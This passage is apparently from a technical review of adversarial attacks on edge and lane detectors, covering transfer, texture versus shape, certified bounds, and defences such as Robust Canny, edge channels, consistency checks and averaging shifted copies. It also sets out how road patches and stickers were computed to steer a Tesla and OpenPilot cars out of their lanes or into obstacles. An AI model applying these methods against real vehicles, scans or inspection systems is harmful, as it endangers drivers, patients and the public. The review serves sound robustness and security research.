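This product is large if the new image changes the layer's values a lot and in the same direction as the guide did. The budget directly limits only how much the pixels can change, so the new image can change the layer's values more than the guide did and still stay within the budget.

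Huang and colleagues used ResNet18 as the source model on CIFAR-10 and targeted the fifth of its seven layers. Their method lowered the accuracy of GoogLeNet, another classifier, to 37.7 per cent, compared with 45.1 per cent for MI-FGSM with the same total number of iterations. On two other networks, it lowered accuracy by 3 and 5 percentage points more than MI-FGSM did.

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of a middle layer to opposing effects. In deeper layers, the guide direction is closer to one that fools many networks at once, and the network's output depends on these layers more linearly, so pushing in a straight line works better. But close to the output, the source network's boundary between classes becomes so straight that it no longer resembles the boundaries in other networks. To test this last point, they inserted three extra layers near the end of ResNet18. Transfer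 from the late layers deteriorated less when they put nonlinear functions between the added layers.

That last effect probably doesn't explain the results on HED, because each side output is only one small layer away from its stage, so the fifth is no closer to a final decision than the third. The attacks also differ, since Cosgrove and Yuille push a side output towards a chosen edge map and do not use a guide image. In both experiments, middle layers transfer best, which suggests that different networks are most alike there.

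For an attack to transfer between HED and a classifier, it seems that both networks must respond to the same information somewhere before their outputs. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute exactly the same function but arrange their internal values differently. An altered image harms both equally, whereas a change made directly to one network's internal values usually fails in the other. HED and a classifier compute different functions, so an image altered to harm one won't automatically harm the other.

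### Texture or shape

Cosgrove and Yuille tested the texture explanation with two ResNet50 classifiers. One was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the other was also trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a set of repainted copies. The copies keep the overall shapes but replace the fine texture, so a network trained on them has to rely more on shape. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

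| Attack on HED | ImageNet only | With Stylized-ImageNet | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 74.1 | −1.5 |
| Untargeted | 46.2 | 41.0 | −5.2 |
| Suppression | 45.5 | 51.8 | +6.3 |
| Activation with input diversity | 35.0 | 48.8 | +13.8 |

The network that relies less on texture does better under the activation and suppression attacks but worse under the untargeted attack, which becomes the most damaging of the three. Disturbed texture alone can't explain this, because that network should then do better under all three attacks. Cosgrove and Yuille suggest that the untargeted attack affects shape more, and that the other two affect texture more.

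This interpretation is less obvious for attacks that suppress edges, since removing edges should hurt a network that relies on shape. But strong outlines tend to survive these attacks, so they may mostly erase weak edges within fur or foliage.

Some of the improvement may be unrelated to texture. Cosgrove and Yuille note that training on stylised pictures also makes networks more tolerant of random noise. They did not try shuffled perturbations on the second network. On the first, shuffled activation perturbations (made without input diversity) lowered performance by only about 4 points, so better noise tolerance is unlikely to explain the whole 13.8-point gain. The comparison also uses only one network of each kind, and two networks trained in the same way can differ in robustness.

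### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a general explanation of transfer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from an image x. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker alters each image within the budget to make y·f(x) as low as possible.

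Suppose an attacker can shift any feature by 0.5 (the numbers are invented). A feature that averages 0.8 still averages 0.3 after the attack, so it is robust. A feature that averages 0.3 drops to −0.2 and points to the wrong class, so it is fragile. Networks learn to use both kinds because both predict the label on ordinary photographs. If two networks learn the same fragile features from similar data, a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both.

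To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph slightly so that a classifier assigned it to a wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, all the new labels look wrong. They trained new classifiers on these photographs and tested them on unaltered ones with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy, the new classifiers reached 63.3 per cent when the wrong classes were chosen at random. They reached 43.7 per cent when each class had its own fixed wrong label, even though a classifier relying on the visible content would then have learned to give wrong answers. The classifiers must therefore have learned something useful from the alterations.

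They then trained five network designs on a collection of this kind made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from it were also fooled more often by ordinary ResNet-50 perturbations. This is what the explanation predicts, although five designs are a small sample.

Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and are no use for training a new classifier. So fragile features are not the only cause of adversarial examples, but they may still cause the ones that transfer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features are entangled with robust ones, so perturbations that look meaningless are related to what people see. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose a different mechanism in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. A network that represents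 more concepts than it has dimensions has to let them overlap, so changing one disturbs others. Networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, which would also make attacks transfer.

Two recent studies suggest that ordinary classifiers share fewer weaknesses than this account implies. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports almost no similarity in adversarial sensitivity between ordinary classifiers, and only weak transfer between them. Classifiers trained to resist attacks had more similar sensitivities, and simple attacks transferred better among them. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), perturbations computed on ordinary networks tend to work only on the source network and closely related ones, while those computed on resistant networks transfer better because they target more general features.

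Edges are among the most general visual features, so attacks on HED may have to alter general features, even though HED was not trained to resist attacks. An attack on a classifier can instead exploit details peculiar to that classifier. This would explain why attacks on HED harmed the ResNets far more than attacks on VGG16 did. However, the comparison is uncertain because other researchers found much stronger transfer from VGG16.

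The fragile-feature account also needs an extra assumption to cover HED. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's usefulness with respect to a label, and HED's labels are boundaries, not object classes. A faint pattern that predicts a boundary may not help a classifier recognise a sofa. The account works if HED kept the features its backbone learned from ImageNet, or if the same features happen to be useful for both tasks.

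### Outlines, interiors and backgrounds

If damaged edges cause transfer, perturbations near the outlines of objects should do more harm than perturbations elsewhere. *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) studied this on object detectors. It limited how many pixels an attack could change, but not how much the attack could change each pixel, so its attacks can draw visible lines.

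They first compared areas inside, outside and along the outline in 500 images with nine detectors. Their score measures how much perturbing an area changes the detector's prediction, on a scale from the least to the most effective area of the image. The outline scored highest for every detector, but only 0.3 to 5.0 percentage points above the inside. Areas outside the object scored far lower, at 8 to 12 per cent, compared with 15 to 31 per cent for the outline.

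They then tried to make people in 1,000 photographs undetectable by changing at most 5 per cent of the pixels in each person's area. Faster R-CNN detected 98.3 per cent of the people in the clean photographs, 85.0 per cent after an attack confined to a square patch, 28.3 per cent after one on a grid and 9.7 per cent after one along the outline. An attack that could choose scattered pixels freely reduced detection slightly further, to 8.8 per cent, so the outline is a good place to attack but not the only one.

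The outline attacks also transferred. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on three detectors together, this time changing around 15 per cent of each object's pixels, and tested them on 15 other detectors. The average detection rate fell by 22 points for the outline and by about 15 for the next best patterns.

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) studied small adversarial perturbations against classifiers. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they averaged 2,700 perturbations computed on 270 networks. A perturbation from one network looks like noise, but the average often resembles the photographed object with its light and dark areas reversed. When 48 people saw only these averages and had 20 classes to choose from, they picked the correct class 80.7 per cent of the time.

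The researchers then split each averaged perturbation into the part on the object and the part on the background, and set every change to about 5 grey levels. Four test networks classified 81.8 per cent of the clean photographs correctly. The object part alone lowered their accuracy to between 32.2 and 37.0 per cent, depending on the attack, and the background part alone lowered it only to between 60.6 and 69.0 per cent, although the background was larger. Menn and colleagues call the object part the "contour", but it includes everything inside the outline, so their results can't separate the effect of damaged edges from that of damaged texture.

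Adding a reversed copy of an object to the photograph lowers the object's contrast. Menn and colleagues had to average over hundreds of classifiers to make this common component visible, while an attack on edges may produce something similar directly. But lowering contrast resembles suppression more than activation, and suppression transfers less well, so adding false structure must account for much of the transfer from HED.

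### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most informative source model would be an edge detector trained from scratch, without VGG16's weights or any ImageNet photographs. The 200 training photographs in BSDS500 are probably too few to train a network of this size. Researchers could instead train it to reproduce Canny's output on a large collection of other pictures. Training it on HED's output would be riskier, because it might also learn HED's weaknesses. The new detector could be a poor source of attacks simply because it is very inaccurate, so researchers would need to check its edge maps first.

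If perturbations from this detector harmed the ResNets as much as HED's do, shared low-level features would be the best explanation. If VGG16 no longer lost more than ResNet18, the extra 17 points it loses with HED's perturbations would probably come from inherited weights. If the perturbations did no more harm than shuffled copies of them, transfer would depend on features that HED and the classifiers had both learned from ImageNet.

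To test the roles of texture and outlines, researchers could make three versions of a HED perturbation, each with the same number of pixels. One would keep only the part near an object's outline, one only the part inside the object and one only the part in the background. Applying all three to both ResNet50 networks would show whether the one trained on stylised pictures is more sensitive to changes at outlines and less sensitive to changes inside objects.

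The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues could also be adapted to edges. Researchers would alter each photograph until HED produced the edge map of a different photograph, then train a new detector on the altered photographs paired with those wrong maps. If the new detector then found the true edges in clean photographs, that would show that the perturbations made against HED contain features that really predict edges. The perturbation budget would have to be very small, because at ε = 16 an attack can draw the wrong edges as faint but real lines, which the new detector could learn to find.

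## Can edge detection be made robust?

How much an attacker can achieve against a simple fixed filter can be calculated with arithmetic. The Sobel filter, for example, measures how steeply brightness changes in one direction by multiplying each pixel in a 3×3 block by a weight and adding the results. The version that responds to vertical lines has weights −1, 0 and 1 in the top and bottom rows and −2, 0 and 2 in the middle row.

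Suppose a vertical line separates a dark area from one that is h grey levels brighter. Beside the line, the filter's response is h + 2h + h = 4h. To change it as much as possible, an attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε. The absolute values of the weights sum to 8, so the response changes by at most 8ε. A step of 2ε also produces a response of 8ε, so the attacker can erase any step of up to 2ε or create one in a uniform area.

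A detector also needs a threshold. Suppose ε = 8 and the detector marks every response above 64, the largest response that an attacker can produce in a uniform area.

| Step (grey levels) | Clean response | Response under attack | Does the detector mark it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 64 | never |
| 20 | 80 | 16 to 144 | yes, unless an attacker erases it |
| 40 | 160 | 96 to 224 | always |

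With this threshold, the detector is certain to find steps of more than 4ε, or 32 grey levels, and never marks a uniform area.

No other detector can improve on 4ε in general. Suppose one picture has a step of 32 grey levels, and another is uniform over the same area, at the middle brightness. The two differ by 16 levels at each pixel there, so a third picture halfway between them differs from each by 8. With ε = 8, an attacker can turn either original into this third picture. A detector gives the third picture only one edge map, which is wrong for one of the originals. A learned detector can avoid this error only where the rest of the picture shows that there must be a boundary, whatever its contrast.

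Simple filters therefore limit the damage an attacker can do but do not prevent it. HED loses much more accuracy than this limit makes unavoidable. With ε = 4, an attacker can change the step between two areas by at most 8 grey levels, yet the inverse-target attack lowered HED's ODS F-score from 0.775 to 0.445.

### Canny and Robust Canny

Canny first smooths the picture by averaging neighbouring pixels. Horizontal and vertical Sobel filters then give the size and direction of the brightness change at each pixel, and non-maximum suppression thins the lines. Two thresholds sort the remaining pixels into strong, weak and non-edge. Finally, hysteresis keeps the strong pixels and any weak ones connected to them.

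Smoothing averages out scattered changes to single pixels, but it does not protect a long, straight step in brightness. An attacker can darken the entire bright side and brighten the entire dark side, and averaging leaves these uniform shifts unchanged. Hysteresis can even amplify a small change, because if a long, weak line depends on one strong pixel, pushing that pixel below the upper threshold removes the whole line.

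In *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?*, Sun, Li and colleagues add a noise-masking stage to the Canny edge detector and call the result Robust Canny. Right after measuring the brightness changes, and before thinning the edges, Robust Canny sets every value below a threshold α to zero. The researchers credit this stage with removing small disturbances early.

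The extra stage probably contributes less than Sun and colleagues suggest. If α is below Canny's lower threshold, masking removes only pixels that the threshold would have removed anyway. It also doesn't affect the thinning of stronger pixels, because a weaker neighbour never displaces a stronger one. If α is above the lower threshold, masking has the same effect as raising that threshold to α. Any gain must therefore come from stricter settings. Sun and colleagues report that more smoothing and higher thresholds improve robustness but somewhat reduce accuracy on clean images.

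### Attacking a detector without a usable gradient

Canny's hard thresholds have zero slope almost everywhere, so they give an attacker no usable gradient. A defence that relies on them can look strong only because the attack failed to find the right direction.

A fair test needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence and aimed at the whole system. Sun and colleagues use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018. The attacker runs the real detector to get its output, then computes the gradient using smooth approximations of the steps that have no useful gradient of their own.

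For example, suppose a detector marks a pixel if its response g is at least 100. At g = 95 the output is 0, and a slightly larger g would not change it. A possible stand-in is the sigmoid σ((g − 100)/10), which has a slope of about 0.024 at the same point. The attacker now knows that raising g brings the pixel closer to being an edge, and a rise of 5 is enough to change the real output. (The numbers are invented.)

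BPDA is a weaker attack when its stand-in is poor, so the best attack could reduce accuracy further than BPDA does. Sun and colleagues also checked the system with SPSA, which needs no stand-in because it estimates gradients by comparing the system's outputs for slightly different images.

### Classifying pictures by their edges alone

To see whether edges could make image recognition more robust, Sun and colleagues trained classifiers that receive only an edge map. They attacked the detector and the classifier together. The table shows the percentage accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes, with ε = 25.

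| Attack | RCF | Canny | Robust Canny |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.15 | 88.32 | 87.00 |
| FGSM | 50.07 | 66.98 | 79.03 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 3.37 | 54.07 | 78.53 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.18 | 39.99 | 76.75 |

RCF, the only learned edge detector of the three, gives the best result on clean pictures and the worst under attack. Canny loses another 14 points between 10 and 40 attack steps, while Robust Canny loses less than 2, so a longer attack might lower Canny's score further.

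These figures, like Borji's results with HED and Canny, measure classification, not the quality of the edge maps. Fashion-MNIST also suits Canny, because many of the clothes, like the digits in MNIST, differ from their black background by more than the 50 grey levels an attacker can erase with this budget.

Sun and colleagues then compared edge-based classifiers with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked pictures with their correct labels. The next table gives accuracy in per cent. For ImageNet, they used a faster variant of adversarial training.

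| Dataset | ε | Edges, clean | Edges, 10 steps | Edges, 40 steps | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, 10 steps | Adversarial training, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 25 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 76.8 | 87.0 | 74.8 | 72.6 |
| CelebA (faces) | 8 | 94.5 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 92.8 | 82.6 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 79.2 | 45.3 | 33.1 | 76.5 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4 | 48.2 | 24.5 | 19.5 | 48.1 | 23.7 | 22.3 |
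| ImageNet | 4 | 64.1 | 31.2 | 22.7 | 55.5 | 30.5 | 30.2 |

After 10 attack steps, the edge-based classifiers and adversarial training are about level on the last three datasets. After 40 steps, the edge-based classifiers are clearly behind on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where their accuracy has fallen by 12 and 8 points. Adversarial training loses less than 2 points over the same steps. A longer attack might lower the edge-based scores further, so the true gap could be larger.

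The edge-based system for these three datasets combines Robust Canny's output with edges from a small convolutional network. Sun and colleagues added the network because Robust Canny alone lost too much detail. On CIFAR-10, a classifier using only Robust Canny scored 67.9 per cent on clean pictures and 36.3 per cent after 40 attack steps. With only the small network's edges, it scored 87.1 and 0.8 per cent. Combining the two restored much of the clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack by 3 points compared with Robust Canny alone. Even Robust Canny alone was less accurate under attack than adversarial training, which scored 44.2 per cent.

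### Adding edges to the photograph

A classifier can also use edges alongside the original photograph. In *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Borji adds a Canny edge map to the image as an extra input channel and trains the classifier on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. The program computes a new edge map from each image it classifies.

On CIFAR-10, under 40 steps of PGD with ε = 8, this raised accuracy to 66.1 per cent, from 45.0 per cent for an adversarially trained classifier without edges. With ε = 32, it raised accuracy from 5.6 to 39.2 per cent.

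Much of this gain may come from the way Borji ran the attack. The attack treated the edge map as part of the input and changed it directly, but the program then discarded the altered map and computed a new one. When the program kept the altered map, accuracy was 15.5 per cent at ε = 8 and 0.6 per cent at ε = 32. The higher scores therefore came from a different system than the one the attack targeted. A proper adaptive attack would change only the photograph and account for how the edge map changes in response.

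Borji ran adaptive attacks, using either HED or a learned imitation of Canny, only on classifiers that take only edges as input. He suggests that such attacks may be even less effective against the full system, but he did not test this. When he added edges to two faster methods of adversarial training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 10 steps of PGD rose much less, from 38.1 to 41.6 per cent with one method and from 44.9 to 45.2 per cent with the other.

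Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learnable edge detectors can make deep convolutional neural networks more robust*, add a small branch of edge filters to an ordinary classifier. Each filter has a fixed pattern of positive and negative weights, much like Sobel's, but the model learns the size of each weight during training. A threshold layer then keeps only responses above a set percentage of the strongest one, usually 60 or 80 per cent, and turns them into a binary map. The classifier uses this map together with its usual features.

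In Ding and colleagues' examples, attacks changed the binary map by no more than two pixels. This is plausible, because a small perturbation rarely pushes a response across such a high threshold. But the attack still changes the classifier's other features, so a stable edge map does not guarantee the right answer.

With ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, the branch raised VGG16's accuracy from 28.6 to 45.6 per cent under FGSM, but only from 1.9 to 8.1 per cent under eight steps of PGD. ResNet34 gained half a percentage point under PGD. Networks that already had strong defences gained less than one point when the branch was added. Ding and colleagues describe the overall effect as "not that significant".

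Their attack was only partly adaptive. They used FGSM to compare three ways of computing the gradient through the threshold layer. When the attack treated the layer as passing gradients through unchanged, VGG16 with the branch kept 64.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 44.9 per cent with a sigmoid stand-in and to 44.4 per cent when the attack ignored the branch altogether. An unsuitable stand-in can make a defence look about 20 points better than it is. They ignored the branch in all other attacks, so the tests do not show what a longer attack through the edge filters would do.

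There are also reasons for caution about the figures. An earlier version of the paper, *Edge Detectors Can Make Deep Convolutional Neural Networks More Robust* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), reports its FGSM and PGD results as the best of five runs, while the journal article reports the same figures as averages. On Tiny ImageNet, some scores under attack are higher than the clean accuracy, possibly because the attacks used only pictures the network had first classified correctly. If so, the comparison leaves out the accuracy lost on clean pictures when the branch is added. On CIFAR-10, ResNet34's clean accuracy fell from 79.2 to 74.7 per cent.

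### Using edges to detect an attack

A system that cannot resist a perturbation may still be able to detect it. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a network that estimates the distance and object class of every pixel in a street scene. In an unaltered image, brightness, distance and class usually all change at the edge of a car, but an attack tends to disrupt this agreement.

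Klingner and colleagues' method extracts edges from the image, the depth map and the segmentation, and compares each pair using SSIM. It raises an alarm if at least two of the three similarities fall below their thresholds. They set the thresholds so that about 5 per cent of clean images cause a false alarm. They also added a term to the training loss that rewards consistent edges.

The table gives the percentage of images that caused an alarm in each of two collections of street scenes. Here ε is the root-mean-square size of the perturbation, not its maximum.

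| Dataset and disturbance | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, PGD | 6 | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 |
| KITTI, random noise | 6 | 12 | 49 | 96 | 100 |
| Cityscapes, PGD | 10 | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes, random noise | 11 | 49 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

On KITTI, the method detects the smallest attacks no better than chance, and Klingner and colleagues note that PGD can do considerable damage at ε = 4 or less without causing an alarm. Random noise causes alarms more often than PGD does, so an alarm is a sign of a disturbed image rather than of a deliberate attack. The network processes 20 images a second, so a 5 per cent false alarm rate would produce an average of one false alarm a second.

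Klingner and colleagues ran an adaptive attack designed to make both outputs wrong while keeping their edges consistent with the image and with each other. On KITTI at ε = 8, the alarm rate was 74 per cent without the consistency goal and 76 to 77 per cent with it. They conclude that even an attacker who knows the method cannot evade it.

The attack may have been poorly suited to the task. It maximised the errors in distance and class everywhere, which almost inevitably breaks up the edges. An attacker could instead aim for a specific false scene, such as an empty road where a person is standing, with matching outlines in both outputs. Klingner and colleagues did not test such an attack. They did test O-PGD, which other researchers had designed to evade detection methods, and it lowered the alarm rate on KITTI at ε = 8 to 62 per cent.

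The method might also work for a detector with a single output, such as HED. A version that compared only the image and the segmentation detected 98 per cent of FGSM attacks on Cityscapes at ε = 4, but only 4 per cent at ε = 2. For HED, the equivalent would be comparing its edge map with simple brightness differences in the photograph. Converting the edges to yes-or-no values helps Canny resist small changes, but it made attacks harder to detect. On KITTI at ε = 8, it lowered the detection rate for FGSM from 97 to 38 per cent.

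### Averaging over shifted copies

A perturbation depends on precise pixel positions, so moving the image slightly can weaken it. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, use this idea in a defence that needs no retraining. They shift the image by up to d pixels in each direction, compute the network's internal features for every shifted copy, move the features back into place and average them. With d = 3 there are 7 × 7 = 49 copies. Realigning the features before averaging blurs boundaries less than smoothing the image would.

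The attack causes an error in the features of each copy. If the errors in N copies are uncorrelated, averaging shrinks them to 1/√N of their original size, or about 14 per cent for 49 copies. If they have equal sizes and an average correlation ρ, the remaining share is √(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ). Under an adaptive attack on a transformer classifier, Lao and colleagues measured average correlations between 0.09 and 0.41, depending on the layer. For 49 copies, the formula gives a remaining error of 33 to 65 per cent, so averaging helps much less than it would with uncorrelated errors.

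They report that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 46.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 classification under 100 steps of PGD. The defence raised this to 55.2 per cent when the attack ignored the averaging. When an adaptive attack computed gradients through every shifted copy, the score was 52.4 per cent, which keeps about two thirds of the improvement.

Lao and colleagues argue that the memory needed for an adaptive attack is itself a form of protection, because attacking one ImageNet-sized picture took 10.6 gigabytes instead of 0.35. This protection is weak because an attacker can process the shifted copies one at a time and add up their gradients, which takes longer but needs far less memory.

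The main results for the averaging method on other tasks do not include an adaptive attack. In stereo matching, a network estimates distance from the shift of each pixel between two camera views. PGD with a budget of about 1.3 grey levels produced an average error of 64.0 pixels, which the averaging method reduced to 18.0. But 71 per cent of the pixels still had a large error, down from 85 per cent. Randomised smoothing, a simpler defence that adds random noise to the input, had a lower average error of 11.1 at this budget, but the averaging method did better at budgets of about 2.6 and 5.1 grey levels. In optical flow, which estimates how each pixel moves between two video frames, the averaging method reduced the error by up to 29 per cent.

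The segmentation results are the closest evidence here of how such a defence would affect edge maps, because Lao and colleagues scored the pixels near object boundaries separately. The table gives boundary mean intersection over union on Cityscapes, in per cent. CosPGD and SegPGD are versions of the PGD attack for tasks with an output at every pixel.

| Attack | ε | No defence | 9 copies (d = 1) | 49 copies (d = 3) |
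|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 2 | 15.1 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| CosPGD | 4 | 13.7 | 18.6 | 23.3 |
| CosPGD | 8 | 12.2 | 15.6 | 18.6 |
| SegPGD | 2 | 1.1 | 6.1 | 22.1 |
| SegPGD | 4 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 9.3 |
| SegPGD | 8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

The boundaries improve in every case, but at ε = 8 SegPGD still destroys them almost completely. An adaptive attack would probably lower all the defended scores. The same experiment would be easy to run on HED by shifting each photograph, moving the side outputs back into place and averaging them before fusing them.

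### Training the edge detector itself

None of these studies makes a learned edge detector more robust and then scores its edge maps on BSDS500. The most direct approach would be to train HED on attacked photographs. If δ is the perturbation, adversarial training looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(X + δ, y; θ) ],

where X is a training photograph, y its human-drawn map and L the loss. The inner maximum is the untargeted attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on its results. A ten-step attack would make each training update about eleven times as expensive, because it adds ten gradient computations to the usual one.

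The choice of budget matters more for edges than for most labels, because a faint perturbation can create or remove a real step in brightness but does not turn a cat into a dog. At ε = 16, the general limit of 4ε is 64 grey levels. A detector that learned to ignore everything an attacker can draw with this budget would probably also miss many real but faint boundaries, such as the one between the mountain and the sky in Cosgrove and Yuille's buffalo photograph. Budgets of 2 or 4, with limits of 8 and 16 grey levels, would be more reasonable.

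Adversarial training would probably still lower accuracy on clean images. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, it lowered clean accuracy from 91.9 to 76.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 76.4 to 55.5 per cent on ImageNet. It is unknown how much HED's score of 0.775 would fall. BSDS500 has only 200 training photographs, so a network might also learn to resist attacks on those photographs but remain vulnerable on new ones.

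Adversarial training gives no guarantee against a stronger attack, whereas a certified bound proves that no perturbation within the budget can change the output. The arithmetic for the Sobel filter is a bound of this kind, but it becomes useless when applied layer by layer to a deep network such as HED, whose backbone has 13 layers of filters. If each layer could triple a change in the worst case (an invented figure), the bound after 13 layers would be about 1.6 million times ε.

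Randomised smoothing gives a better bound. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that if a two-way decision is the same with probability p when random noise of standard deviation s is added to the input, no perturbation shorter than s·Φ⁻¹(p) can change the majority decision. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and a perturbation's length is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Researchers could apply this bound to each pixel of an edge map separately.

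For HED, the guarantee would cover only very small perturbations. With noise of 25 grey levels and p = 0.99, it covers perturbations up to length 25 × 2.33 ≈ 58. A value in HED's deepest side output depends on 115,248 colour values, and changing all of them by ε gives a perturbation of length about 339ε. The guarantee therefore holds only up to ε ≈ 0.17 grey levels, while the published attacks start at ε = 1.

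## What does this mean for lane, medical and inspection systems?

Lane-keeping systems, programs that outline organs on medical scans, and inspection cameras that detect cracks all need to find boundaries. Researchers have attacked lane detectors and medical segmentation networks directly, but these aren't general edge detectors like HED. The results show what can go wrong in related tasks, but they can't replace tests of edge detectors.

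### Who could alter the image?

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the stage of learning they affect and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It would class the attacks on HED as evasion attacks because they alter the input of a trained model, whereas poisoning attacks corrupt the training.

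For boundary detectors, the most important part of an attacker's capability is where they can make changes. A digital attack alters pixel values after the camera has recorded them, so the attacker needs access to the image stream or the stored files. The attacks on HED are digital. A physical attack alters the scene, for example with stickers. It has no budget ε, but the attacker can reach only part of the scene, and the change has to work at different distances and in different light without making people suspicious.

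An attacker with digital access to a car would usually have no need to fool its lane detector with an adversarial example, because they could steer the car directly. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Tencent Keen Security Lab took control of the driver-assistance computer in a Tesla Model S and could then steer the car with a wireless gamepad. Scans and inspection photographs, however, are files that may pass through several computers before a program analyses them.

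| Use | Who might alter the input | Likely kind of change | Effect of a missing boundary | Effect of a false boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | a stranger with access to the road | physical | the car drifts or returns control to the driver | the car follows the wrong line |
| Organ and tumour outlines | someone with access to stored scans | digital | treatment may miss part of a tumour | treatment may damage healthy tissue |
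| Crack and defect inspection | an owner, contractor or supplier who gains from a pass | physical or digital | a defect goes unrepaired | a needless repair or rejection |

### False lanes on a real road

The Tesla's lane detector was secret, but researchers at Tencent Keen Security Lab extracted the software from the car, fed it altered images and read the results. One large network handled lane detection and other tasks. Its lane output was a grid of 416 by 640 values, similar in form to an edge map. While preparing the images, the software also ran a boundary detector, possibly an improved version of Canny.

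Erasing a lane line was difficult. Strong digital noise around the line made it disappear, but weaker noise had little effect. Patches around a real line also removed it from the car's display, though the researchers thought a driver would notice even the smallest arrangement that worked.

Creating a line was easier. Three small squares in a camera image were enough to make the network detect a lane with high confidence. A few small stickers on the ground at a junction led the self-steering car into the oncoming lane. *Too Good to Be Safe*, another study with a Tesla Model S, also reports that unobtrusive markings can create a false lane.

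The Keen researchers suspect that Tesla trained the network on many broken and partly hidden lane lines. This could explain both results, since a network that fills in gaps will still find a damaged line but may also join a few isolated marks into a new one. HED's edges were also easier to create than to remove, though probably for a different reason.

As InsideEVs reported in *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla did not consider the scenario realistic and expected drivers to take over if the car failed to recognise lanes. That response addresses the erasing attack better than the false-lane attack, because a system that confidently detects a false lane has no basis for warning the driver.

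### Would a driver have time to react?

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed a road patch that looks like an ordinary repair with dirt on it. To attack OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, they computed the patch's grey stains so that the detected lane bends to one side. The real lane lines stay visible, and the stains are always darker than the lines.

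If a patch fools the lane detector in only one frame, a car travelling at 45 miles an hour moves sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres, because OpenPilot can turn the steering by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds. The patch therefore has to keep working as the car approaches, and every steering error changes the camera's next view. To account for this, Sato and colleagues simulated the car's path while computing the patch, redrew each camera frame from the car's new position and averaged the gradients over all the frames.

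They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, an average driver's reaction time. To leave its lane, the car had to move sideways 0.735 metres on a motorway or 0.285 metres on a narrower local road. They ran four kinds of test.

| Test | How the attack entered the system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios from recorded drives | patch added to the video digitally | success in 97.5 to 100%, after about 0.9 seconds on average |
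| Model road at 1:12 scale | printed patch, filmed by the OpenPilot camera | steering command of 24.5° left, compared with 0.9° right without the patch |
| Driving simulator | patch on the virtual road | collisions from all 18 starting positions |
| Toyota Camry on a dead-end road | false lane positions inserted into the software | the car hit cardboard boxes in all 10 runs, and in none of 10 runs without the attack |

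On the model road, a printed patch produced false lane positions, and in the Camry runs, the car followed such positions into an obstacle. Both could plausibly happen together on a real road, but this is an inference, because none of these tests put a full-size patch in front of a moving car.

The perturbation is also much larger than those used on HED. The patches in the main tests were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, and the strongest stains differed from the road surface by about 51 grey levels out of 255. The attack depends more on disguising the patch than on making it invisible. In a survey of 100 people with driving experience, fewer than a quarter said they would have taken over before the patch began to affect the car, even with the most visible of three designs.

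Drawing a false white line worked less well than the computed patch. With a 36-metre area to paint, the best straight line succeeded in 54 per cent of scenarios and the patch in all of them. With a 12-metre area, the line succeeded in 2.5 per cent and the patch in 66 per cent.

### Transfer between lane detectors

Sato and colleagues also tested patches computed for one version of OpenPilot's lane detector on two other versions. The three versions differ considerably in design, and the smallest has less than half as many parameters as the largest. The transferred patches succeeded in 63 per cent of cases on average, compared with 90 to 100 per cent for patches computed on the attacked version. All three detectors come from the same project, and the researchers could not test Tesla's or General Motors' systems because they are closed. The researchers did not compare the transferred patches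 with random stains of the same size.

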